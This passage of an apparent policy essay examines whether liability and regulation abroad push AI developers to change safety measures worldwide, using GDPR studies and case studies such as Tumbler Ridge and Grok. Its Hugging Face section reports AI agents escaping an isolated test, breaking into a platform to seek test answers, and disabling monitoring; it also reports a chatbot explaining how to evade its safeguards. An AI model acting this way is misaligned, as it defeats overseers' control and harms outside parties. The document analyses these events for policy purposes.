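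In the worked example, extending the measure from country A to the rest of the world would have cost the developer another 20 (V minus D) and saved 19 in payments, so the developer kept the measure in A only. If a second version had cost 2 more to maintain, extending the measure would have cost only 18 more, and the developer would have applied it everywhere without any action by a court or legislature.

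S can be large for an American developer, because its home country has many users and active courts. A developer that adds a safety measure in Germany but not in Texas may also face more liability in Texas, because a victim's lawyer can cite the German version as proof that a safer design was practicable. Siegmann and Anderljung discuss a similar effect of the EU's AI Act. If its rules lead a company to discover a danger in Europe, American courts may expect the company to deal with the same danger in the United States. But they add that this could backfire, because a company might keep its European and American products separate so that a problem found in one would not be evidence of a problem in the other.

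### Which AI safety measures can vary by country

The table applies the test to the main things a developer can do about safety in a hosted model.

| Measure | Main cost | Can it vary by country? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | A second training run for a second version | Hardly ever |
| Safety training after the main training | Testing and updating a second version | Yes, at some expense |
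| Testing before release | Experts and computing time, mostly fixed | The findings apply everywhere, but the repair can be local |
| Monitoring use | Software, plus reviewers whose number grows with use | Partly |
| Filters on the model's answers | Computing for each answer, and harmless requests refused | Easily |
| Age checks | A check on each user, and people who give up | Easily |
| Warnings | Almost nothing | Easily |

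Changes to training data are the clearest example of a safety change that applies worldwide. If a developer removes instructions for making pathogens before training, the model will have learned less about making them wherever it runs. A separate version for other countries would need its own training run. GPT-3, a model from 2020, cost an estimated $4.6 million to train, and today's leading models cost far more. A law that required local training data would be an exception. Siegmann and Anderljung worried that the draft AI Act could be read as requiring this. Developers would then have had to build a European version, which would have removed their main reason for having only one.

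In safety training, a developer adjusts a model that has already learned most of what it knows, for example by rewarding it for sending people with questions about doses to a pharmacist. Making two versions this way costs much less than training two models from scratch, but the developer then has to test and run both and repeat the work with every update, which is a good reason to keep only one. A cheaper way to get different behaviour is to train one model to follow instructions that accompany each request, and to add a stricter instruction when the request comes from, say, Germany. The effects of safety training may therefore differ between countries, even though it takes place while the model is being developed.

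If liability in Germany leads a developer to test its model, and the developer finds a way to make the model give dangerous advice, it can use that knowledge to fix the model everywhere. But it can still choose to fix the fault only where it expects to pay damages. Some tests are also less useful abroad than others. Tests in German will mostly help German speakers, though that includes people in Austria and Switzerland, whose courts played no part in prompting the tests.

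Monitoring is harder to classify, and Siegmann and Anderljung are not quite consistent about it. When they discuss liability, they treat monitoring as mostly a fixed cost, which would favour worldwide use, but when they discuss the AI Act, they expect monitoring in more countries to require more staff. Both can be true, because software that flags conversations about violence is cheap to run for everyone, but people have to read what it flags. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 content moderators, according to a 2021 report they cite. A developer could easily run the software worldwide and assign enough reviewers only to countries where missing a threat would be expensive.

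The developer applies filters, age checks and warnings at the end, when it already has a good idea of where the user is. A filter is a separate program that checks an answer before the user sees it, and the developer can switch it on by location. If the filter also blocks harmless questions, V is high, because users elsewhere may move to a competitor whose model will discuss their medicines. Age checks annoy users in much the same way. Warnings cost little to extend to every country and little to vary between countries, so cost does not decide which the developer does. It may add a warning everywhere just to avoid explaining why users in Germany see it and users in Canada don't.

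Location checks can be wrong. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that a good-faith effort, such as checking a user's IP address, would be enough under EU regulation. Under strict liability, however, a developer can still be liable after an honest mistake about where somebody lives. If the patient in Cologne uses a VPN that makes her appear to be in Canada, she gets the version without the filter and may still be able to sue in Germany. This probably adds only a little to D, since most people don't use a VPN to ask about their medication.

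Developers cannot reliably turn safeguards on or off by location in an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it can remove a filter or an age check. That leaves training, and any improvement there reaches everyone who downloads the new version. The developer could publish a weaker version for one country, but people there would soon find the other version.

Liability tends to produce safety measures that apply only in the country where the claims arise. A developer that faces a few claims in Germany will look for the cheapest way to stop them, and filtering German questions about drug doses costs far less than a new training run. The filter may protect Germans from wrong doses as well as a retrained model would, but it does not protect them from harm that begins abroad. If somebody in another country uses the unfiltered version to break into German hospitals' computers, the request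 never passes through the German filter. To prevent that kind of harm, an importing country needs the developer to change the model for everyone.

### What happened when the EU tightened privacy law

The best measurements of the Brussels effect on digital products come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect on May 25, 2018. It allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Fines that large are a much stronger threat than a few dozen product liability claims a year.

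Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before that date and six months after it. When a page loads, it often contacts other companies' servers, for instance to fetch advertisements or record what the visitor does. The study counted the outside domains that each website contacted, and how many of them placed cookies, small files that recognise a returning visitor. It then estimated the immediate change when the law took effect:

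| Website and its audience | All outside domains | Outside domains with cookies |
|---|---|---|
| Both in the EU | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| Website in the EU, audience elsewhere | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Website elsewhere, audience in the EU | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Both outside the EU | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The GDPR does not apply to the websites in the last row, but they still changed a little under a third as much as websites wholly in the EU.

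The change outside the EU did not last. By November 2018, websites in the last row were contacting more outside domains than before the law. Their use of cookies had also returned to its old level by October. Cookie use then fell again in all four groups, around the time Safari and Firefox began to block such cookies. This second fall may therefore have little to do with the law.

The study also has no comparison group of websites that the law could not have influenced. It compares the same websites before and after, so something else that happened in May 2018 could explain part of the drop. Some owners outside the EU may have been unsure whether the law covered them and made the change to avoid a possible fine, rather than to save the cost of a second version. Most of the drop came from less popular websites, and the thousand most popular barely contributed. The leading AI developers are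 more like the popular websites, which can afford lawyers and engineers to treat each country differently.

Two other studies examined companies' privacy policies instead, and their findings appear to conflict. *Filling the Void* (Marotta-Wurgler and Davis, 2024) found that 75% of the firms in its sample used the same policy for American and European users. The researchers compared the policies of 177 firms before and after the GDPR, according to *Catching Spills*, an NYU Law interview with them. Firms were more likely to give Americans a protection if it was cheap to provide, which fits Bradford's theory. But the strongest predictor was whether a firm had an office in the EU, and the study found no support for the idea that firms feared being fined if a European read the wrong policy. Marotta-Wurgler suggests that lawyers in the European office tell their American colleagues how seriously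 to take the law.

For *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019. A large share of American services changed their policies because of the GDPR, but only a small minority gave Americans the full European protection. Most of the services that changed their policies actively limited at least some of the new rights to Europeans. Google and Facebook had announced that their revised policies would apply everywhere, but Frankenreiter concludes that the two companies were unusual.

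Part of the disagreement may come from the studies counting different things, though their samples also differ. A company can publish one worldwide policy with a paragraph that gives extra rights to residents of Europe, so that a single policy provides two levels of protection. Frankenreiter's result is more relevant to AI safety, because a patient in Chile needs the safer answer, and accepting the same document as a German patient doesn't guarantee that she gets it.

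A policy also doesn't guarantee that a firm will follow it. Marotta-Wurgler and Davis found that many firms did not fully comply with the GDPR even in Europe. Peukert and colleagues measured what websites actually did and found that the change outside the EU was small and soon disappeared.

Frankenreiter points out that the reason for a worldwide change also matters. If Google gives Americans more privacy because Americans want it, both sides gain. If it does so only because two versions cost too much, Americans may be stuck with a rule that neither they nor Google would have chosen. In an article for ProMarket, Frankenreiter adds that the cost of keeping separate versions could also lead companies to censor speech worldwide. With AI, if one country awards large damages for false statements about politicians, a developer could restrict what its model says about politicians everywhere. That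 is less likely when the developer can easily limit the change to that country, for example with a filter.

### How far the AI Act will reach

In Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*, written while the Act was still a draft, Alex Engler expected it to have only a limited Brussels effect. Engler went through the main types of system that the Act would cover:

- AI inside products such as medical devices and machinery would probably follow EU rules worldwide, because separate production lines are expensive. But foreign manufacturers and governments would help to write the technical standards, so the EU would not be setting them alone.
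- International platforms would find it hard to separate users by country. LinkedIn's system for recommending job candidates, for example, learns from a network that crosses borders.
- Software that a supplier adapts to each customer, such as a system for one employer to sort applications, would follow the Act only in Europe. The supplier already builds many versions, and code is much easier to vary than a factory.
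- Notices telling people that they are talking to a chatbot would spread to most websites, because adding one is trivial. Phone apps might differ, since companies often publish separate ones for each country.

Siegmann and Anderljung sound more optimistic than Engler, but they disagree with him less than the titles suggest. Like Engler, they expected a strong effect for medical devices and a weak one for systems that governments or local lenders use. They differ mainly on the chatbot notices. Siegmann and Anderljung saw only a modest chance of these spreading, because companies can just as easily show a notice only to Europeans. California had required similar notices since a 2018 law, but by 2022 nobody had published a study of whether companies used them elsewhere.

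If Engler is right about the notices, they will be among the most visible results of the Act but among the least important for safety, because a patient who knows she is talking to a machine can still get the wrong dose from it. Similarly, a developer that mentions the AI Act in its annual report shows only that it is aware of the Act. To show that the Act changed the model, someone would have to compare the model's behaviour before and after the Act, in Europe and elsewhere, as Peukert and colleagues did with websites.

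Nobody can yet do this for the rules on high-risk systems, which were the main subject of both forecasts. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed those rules to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Bradford predicted in 2014 that the greatest limit on the EU's power over foreign companies would come from inside the EU. The delay fits that prediction, as does the withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. A developer that expects further delays has less reason to redesign a product for the whole world.

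The delay also means that, until the high-risk duties apply, a victim can't use a breach of them to make a court presume that a product was defective.

Almada and Radu (2024), in *The Brussels Side-Effect*, think the Act will probably spread but that it protects fundamental rights poorly because it treats AI as a matter of product safety. An engineer can estimate how often a machine will injure someone and how badly, but it is much harder to quantify discrimination, or many small intrusions that are harmless individually and serious together. Governments that copy the Act would copy this weakness. The EU could also find the weakness harder to correct through treaties, because it was pushing for a Council of Europe convention on AI to follow the same approach.

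Their argument applies at least as well to liability, where countries have often copied laws and there is no evidence that companies have changed their products worldwide. South Korea based its product liability law on the 1985 directive, and that law probably doesn't cover chatbots. If South Korea copied the new directive, its law would cover chatbots but, like the directive, would not cover discrimination.

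## How AI developers have responded to legal pressure abroad and at home

As of December 5, 2026, no court in an importing country is known to have ordered a foreign AI developer to pay damages for a physical or psychological injury. The nearest cases concern other harms. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI, the American developer of the chatbot Grok, to stop repeating a false claim about a German campaign group's funding. Two months later, a Munich court held OpenAI liable to a songwriters' society because ChatGPT reproduced song lyrics. An Ontario ruling reported by The Canadian Press only allowed a copyright suit to continue.

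Few people used chatbots before 2023, injury cases take years, and the victims with the best-known claims chose American courts. The evidence on how developers respond therefore comes mostly from regulators, politicians and lawsuits in the United States.

| Episode | Main pressure | What changed | Where | Did people become safer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023: privacy, no age checks | Regulator's order | Privacy controls, a question about age | Italy, Europe or everywhere, depending on the measure | Hardly |
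| DeepSeek in Italy, 2025–26: privacy, false answers | Two regulators | App withdrawn, later clearer warnings | Italy | Probably not much |
| Grok, 2026: sexualised images of real people | Blocks and investigations in several countries | Limits on editing and creating images | Everywhere, with extra limits in some countries | Partly |
| AI products in the EU: privacy, competition and AI rules | Regulation, or the expectation of it | Late launches and missing features | EU | Unknown |
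| Tumbler Ridge, 2026: no warning to police | Political pressure, then damages claims | More referrals to police, limits on answers about attacks | Partly Canada, mostly everywhere | Plausibly, but nobody has measured it |
| ChatGPT and teenagers, 2025–26: suicide | Damages claims at home | Parental controls, age prediction, retraining | Everywhere, with one delay in the EU | Probably |
| Character.AI, 2024–26: suicide and self-harm | Damages claims at home | No open-ended chats for under-18s | Announced for all countries | Probably, if the age checks work |
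| Hugging Face break-in, 2026 | State investigations, then a lawsuit | More isolated testing, more monitoring | OpenAI's own systems | Unclear |

### Italy's orders against ChatGPT and DeepSeek

Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, ten days after a bug showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and some payment details. The regulator also objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training on personal data, that ChatGPT made false statements about people, and that nothing kept young children from using it. OpenAI blocked Italian users and restored their access four weeks later.

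The changes OpenAI made in between varied by region. Italians had to confirm that they were adults, or that they were at least 13 and had a parent's permission. Everyone in Europe got a form for objecting to the use of their data in training. Users everywhere got a setting that let them keep their conversations out of training, but OpenAI's technology chief, Mira Murati, told Reuters that it resulted from months of work and not from the Italian ban.

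Little of this protects anyone from injury. A 12-year-old could claim to be older, and in December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, partly because of inadequate age checks. OpenAI contested the fine in court. The block also disrupted work in Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub fell by about half in the first two business days, then recovered as more Italians used tools to get around blocks.

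In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the Chinese developer DeepSeek what personal data it collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek answered that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the DeepSeek app disappeared from the Italian app stores. The order could not stop people from using downloaded copies of DeepSeek's open-weight models.

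DeepSeek cooperated more with Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law. The authority opened a case in June 2025 because it thought DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot makes things up. It closed the case around the end of the year after DeepSeek promised clearer and more prominent warnings. DeepSeek also made concessions in South Korea, where it suspended downloads in February 2025 and resumed them in April with a revised privacy policy for Korean users.

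So even a developer whose assets are in China will make some changes to keep access to a foreign market. But these changes were among the cheapest available, and they probably prevent few injuries.

### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or less. Grok posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

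On January 9, 2026, X restricted image requests in public posts to paying subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia soon followed. On January 12 the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. Two days later, California's attorney general announced an investigation too, and X announced two further restrictions:

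- Grok's account on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. This applied to every user in every country.
- Grok would no longer create images of real people in such clothing in countries where that is illegal. X would enforce this by location.

The second restriction creates a regional version of the product, which shows how easily a developer can limit a filter to the countries that demand it. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within about three weeks.

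The restrictions worked only in part. Grok's public posts on X became more restrained, which stopped much of the public humiliation. But the chatbot still often complied when Reuters reporters gave it photographs of themselves and colleagues and asked it to sexualise the images. The reporters often added that the person pictured had not consented. Grok complied in 45 of 55 attempts in mid-January and in 29 of 43 at the end of the month.

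Damages claims can't have done much to cause these changes, because one of the first claims, by the writer Ashley St. Clair in New York, came a day after the second announcement. X was facing blocks, investigations and bad publicity in many countries at once, and American senators had asked Apple and Google to remove its app from their stores.

Private litigation in an importing country later produced a court order. In March 2026, an Amsterdam court ordered xAI to stop Grok from digitally undressing people in the Netherlands without their consent, or pay €100,000 a day. Offlimits, a Dutch organisation that works against online abuse, brought the case. The order is more like regulation than compensation because it specifies the behaviour that has to stop.

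### Products that reached the EU late or not at all

Several developers have responded to European law by keeping a product out of the EU for a time:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard to Americans and Britons in March 2023, but to the EU only in July. Ireland's data protection authority had asked for a privacy assessment, and Google improved its explanations and user controls before the launch.
- Apple introduced its AI features in the United States in October 2024 and on iPhones in the EU the following spring. It blamed the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for large platforms.
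- OpenAI released its video generator Sora in many countries in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025. Britain had to wait as well, so EU law can't be the whole explanation.
- Meta released Llama models that could process images in September 2024, under a licence that gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU. It had complained that European regulation was unpredictable.

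None of these companies blamed product liability. The reasons they gave deserve some suspicion, because a company that wants weaker rules has an interest in blaming the rules for a delay. The company may also have been short of computing power or still translating the product.

It is hard to say whether the delays made Europeans safer. Bard arrived with somewhat better privacy controls, but a late launch by itself only postpones whatever harm the product does. Meta's licence could even have made things worse, because it let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built on the models but barred European companies from adapting the models themselves.

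*Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, notes that some American firms responded to recent EU technology laws by redesigning only their European services. It predicts that the AI Act will spread more widely, and points out that nearly half of the companies that cite the Act in their disclosures are based outside the EU. None of the delays above supports that forecast, since in each case the developer treated Europe separately.

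### What OpenAI changed after Tumbler Ridge

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is the best case for studying how a developer responds to serious injuries in an importing country. Eight people died, the developer admits it had noticed the shooter months earlier, and politicians and victims demanded changes.

OpenAI's first response came before anyone had sued. Canadian ministers met the company on February 24, 2026, two weeks after the shooting, and the government threatened to legislate if OpenAI did not change its practices, according to The Logic. Two days later OpenAI's head of global policy, O’Leary (2026), sent the ministers a letter with four commitments:

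1. OpenAI would keep improving its criteria for telling the police about a user, with advice from Canadian experts.
2. It would set up direct contacts with the Canadian police.
3. ChatGPT would send people in distress to local helplines if it knew where they were.
4. OpenAI would get better at recognising banned users who come back. The shooter had opened a second account, which the company discovered only after her name became public.

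The police contacts are specific to Canada. The promise about helplines covers users everywhere, though the helplines vary by country. Better detection of returning users is a change to OpenAI's general systems, so it should help in other countries too.

OpenAI had already made the most important change before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. O'Leary wrote that the company had revised its referral criteria "several months ago", so neither the shooting nor the Canadian government can have caused the revision. Under the old criteria, OpenAI looked for credible and imminent planning. The new criteria allow for a user who may be about to commit violence but never mentions a target, a method or a date. OpenAI would have reported the shooter's first account under the new criteria, but it had closed that account before the revision.

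American lawsuits may have influenced developers' safety practices. The first major wrongful-death suit against OpenAI, over a California teenager's death, was filed in August 2025. The same day, OpenAI published an account of how it handled dangerous conversations, including when it might report threats against other people to the police. But the company was also under pressure from the press and regulators at the time.

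In March, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, agreed to set up a direct contact between the company and the national police, Barrie 360 reported. Solomon also planned to have the Canadian AI Safety Institute examine OpenAI's model. Few importing countries have an institute that could do that.

OpenAI announced a second round of changes on October 30, when dozens of lawsuits were pending (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026*, 2026). ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks, including the weapons used and how the attackers got them, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. If recent chats showed signs of possible violence, it would also be more cautious about information that could be misused. These limits were due to begin within weeks.

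The lawsuits are a more plausible cause of this second round. In April the plaintiffs complained that OpenAI had never promised to stop ChatGPT from discussing violence with users, and the October limits partly address this complaint. However, the limits also followed a September report in the magazine Mother Jones that ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards, as Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* notes. British Columbia's privacy commissioner was also investigating. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge the commissioner's order for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

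OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to the police from July to September 2026. The company gave no breakdown, so outsiders cannot tell how many users were dangerous or whether the police prevented anything. OpenAI has argued that reporting users too often could distress a young person if officers arrive unannounced, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice* by Edelson PC, which represents the plaintiffs.

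The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI kept quiet about the shooter because a warning would have set a precedent, according to Q107's *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*. They say OpenAI would then have had to report every user planning violence, which would have required a dedicated team and shown the public how often this happened. No court has yet tested the allegation, but if it is true, OpenAI weighed the cost of a safety measure for all its users against the expected cost of staying silent, much as the economic model of liability assumes.

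### Why the families sued in California

In March, Fortune (2026) reported on the first suit, filed locally in British Columbia's Supreme Court over the injuries of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old who was shot three times. According to Newsday, she and the families of the people killed at the school filed seven suits in California on April 29, and their lawyers wanted to move the British Columbia case there too.

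The lawyers gave their reasons for suing in California in CFJC Today's *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and the largest punitive award ever made in Canada is C$1.5 million. In British Columbia, a murdered child's estate cannot claim damages from OpenAI, and the child's relatives usually recover nothing. California has no cap on wrongful-death damages outside medical malpractice. The plaintiffs' American lawyer, Jay Edelson, expected to ask a jury for more than US$1 billion.

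Even that would not hurt OpenAI much, as Edelson conceded. The company was worth US$852 billion in March, so a billion dollars is about 0.12% of its value. A Canadian punitive award that matched the record would be several hundred times smaller still. If British Columbia's law were the only threat, OpenAI would have little financial reason to prevent another such killing there.

The Gebala suit also asks the court to order OpenAI to keep out users it has banned for violent misuse, and to alert the police when its systems identify a real risk of violence. Such an order might matter more than damages, because it would specify what OpenAI must change and a California court could enforce it directly.

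In September, witnesses to the shooting announced 30 more lawsuits, which British Columbia's premier blamed on OpenAI for abandoning mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province sued in the United States later that month. It could have used its own courts, but its attorney general said the United States was where OpenAI decided not to report the shooter (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province wants to spend any award on the community, including a new school.

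OpenAI, which wants the cases moved to British Columbia, also denies that it had a duty to warn the police. McIntyre reports that one plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, relies on a Californian precedent that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. The plaintiff argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but the court may care more about whether the company knew of a danger that others could not see.

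### Chatbots and teenagers in the United States

Changes at home followed a similar pattern, except that damages claims came first. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI on August 26. The company then made several changes:

- In September 2025 it introduced parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, set limits and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress.
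- In October it updated its main model to respond better to users in distress. In the company's own tests on difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's answers met its standards, compared with 77% for the version from August.
- In January 2026 it began to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and to give those it took for minors a more restricted version.

OpenAI offered the parental controls worldwide, and the retrained model serves users in every country. OpenAI introduced age prediction in the EU a few weeks later than elsewhere because of regional requirements. A teenager in Chile therefore got much the same protection as one in California, although no Chilean had sued. The test results suggest an improvement, but OpenAI chose the tests, and nobody has shown that fewer teenagers have died.

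Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company that lets users talk to invented characters, in Florida in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. The company announced new protections for minors the day she sued, and in December it introduced a separate model for teenagers. In May 2025 the judge refused to dismiss most of the case, including product liability claims, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. That October the company said it would end open-ended chats for everyone under 18. The announcement did not limit the ban to the United States. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms.

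The ban shrank Character.AI's audience, so it is stronger evidence of pressure than a warning or a new setting would be. It came about a year after the first suit and five months after the judge's ruling, which had made a trial much more likely. But in September the Federal Trade Commission had demanded information from several chatbot companies, and in the weeks before the ban parents had testified in the Senate and California had passed a law on companion chatbots. The day before Character.AI announced the ban, two senators proposed banning such chatbots for minors.

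The effect of the lawsuits is also hard to separate from the effect of the publicity. The press learned much of what it reported about Raine and Setzer from their parents' complaints, which quoted the conversations at length. Without a right to sue, journalists and senators would have had less to react to. This supports Goldberg and Zipursky's argument that lawsuits help the market and regulators work, but it doesn't show that expected damages alone would have been enough to change developers' behavior.

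The speed of the first changes is also a reason for caution about crediting them to the lawsuits. Character.AI could not have designed its October 2024 protections on the day Garcia sued, and OpenAI was probably already working on some of the measures it described on the day the Raines sued. The companies may have been preparing these measures since the deaths, or may have planned them anyway. Even so, a lawsuit can affect when a company releases measures it had already planned.

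### California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, during a test of the OpenAI models' hacking ability. They had escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. About 700 AI agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face found that the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to the test.

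California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 for unfair competition and public nuisance, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The unfair competition claim accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about its safety. The company allegedly acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Public nuisance covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a whole community.

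Bonta wants the court to order safer practices and take away any profits from the alleged violations. He also asks for $2,500 from each of two OpenAI entities for every violation of the unfair competition law. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. If it instead counted each of a million misled users, the total would be $5 billion.

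OpenAI told the Associated Press that California's suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). That does not answer the charge that OpenAI misled people, but it may affect what a court regards as reasonable care.

OpenAI announced its main changes on August 26, promising more isolated testing environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. The lawsuit did not cause these changes, since it came almost three months later, and Bonta had not yet made his investigation public. The threat of a lawsuit may have contributed. Axios reports that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked the company over the summer to preserve documents. OpenAI also had its own reason to act, because the agents had compromised parts of its research systems.

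It's unclear how well the changes work. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and Bonta cites this in his complaint. If the safeguards improve, people outside the United States will benefit as much as Californians, because a developer cannot easily make its tests safe for only one country.

A similar case would be hard to bring in an importing country. If the agents had broken into a hospital company's network in Cologne during the test, the EU's product liability rules would not have covered the company's losses. The rules also exclude models that a developer has not yet put on the market. The company could try to sue under other German law, but the case would concern something that happened inside a laboratory in another country.

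In the October podcast *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the researcher Risto Uuk describes calls by several members of the European Parliament to close the gap. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the European Commission's technology policy, maintains that the AI Act is sufficient. On August 2, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. About three weeks later, it began asking developers, reportedly including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, about their safety practices. These requests may lead to changes faster than a lawsuit would, though Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has criticised the enforcement so far as too weak.

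### American proposals to widen or limit liability

Liability law in the United States is still moving in both directions. California has widened liability: since January 2026, defendants who developed or used an AI system cannot escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The state's companion chatbot law also lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties called in September for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. The senators argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents.

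Congress has not agreed on even a narrower duty. A Senate bill on children's safety would require online platforms to take reasonable care when they design features that increase minors' engagement, but the version that passed the House leaves this out, according to Axios.

Other proposals would protect developers:

- The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield a developer from many claims when a professional such as a doctor uses its model. The developer would have to publish information about how the model works and where it fails.
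- An Illinois bill, which OpenAI supported in spring 2026, would protect developers of the most advanced models from liability for disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause $1 billion in damage. The developer would have to publish safety reports, and would lose the protection if it had acted intentionally or recklessly.
- In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models.

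A rule like the last one could defeat a claim such as the Tumbler Ridge families', depending on how Congress wrote it. It would not bind a court in British Columbia, but foreign victims would lose their best chance of a large award, and developers would face less of the pressure at home that has so far led to changes for users everywhere. Importing countries that now rely on American plaintiffs would then have more reason to reform their own law. British Columbia, for example, could let the parents of a murdered child claim full damages.
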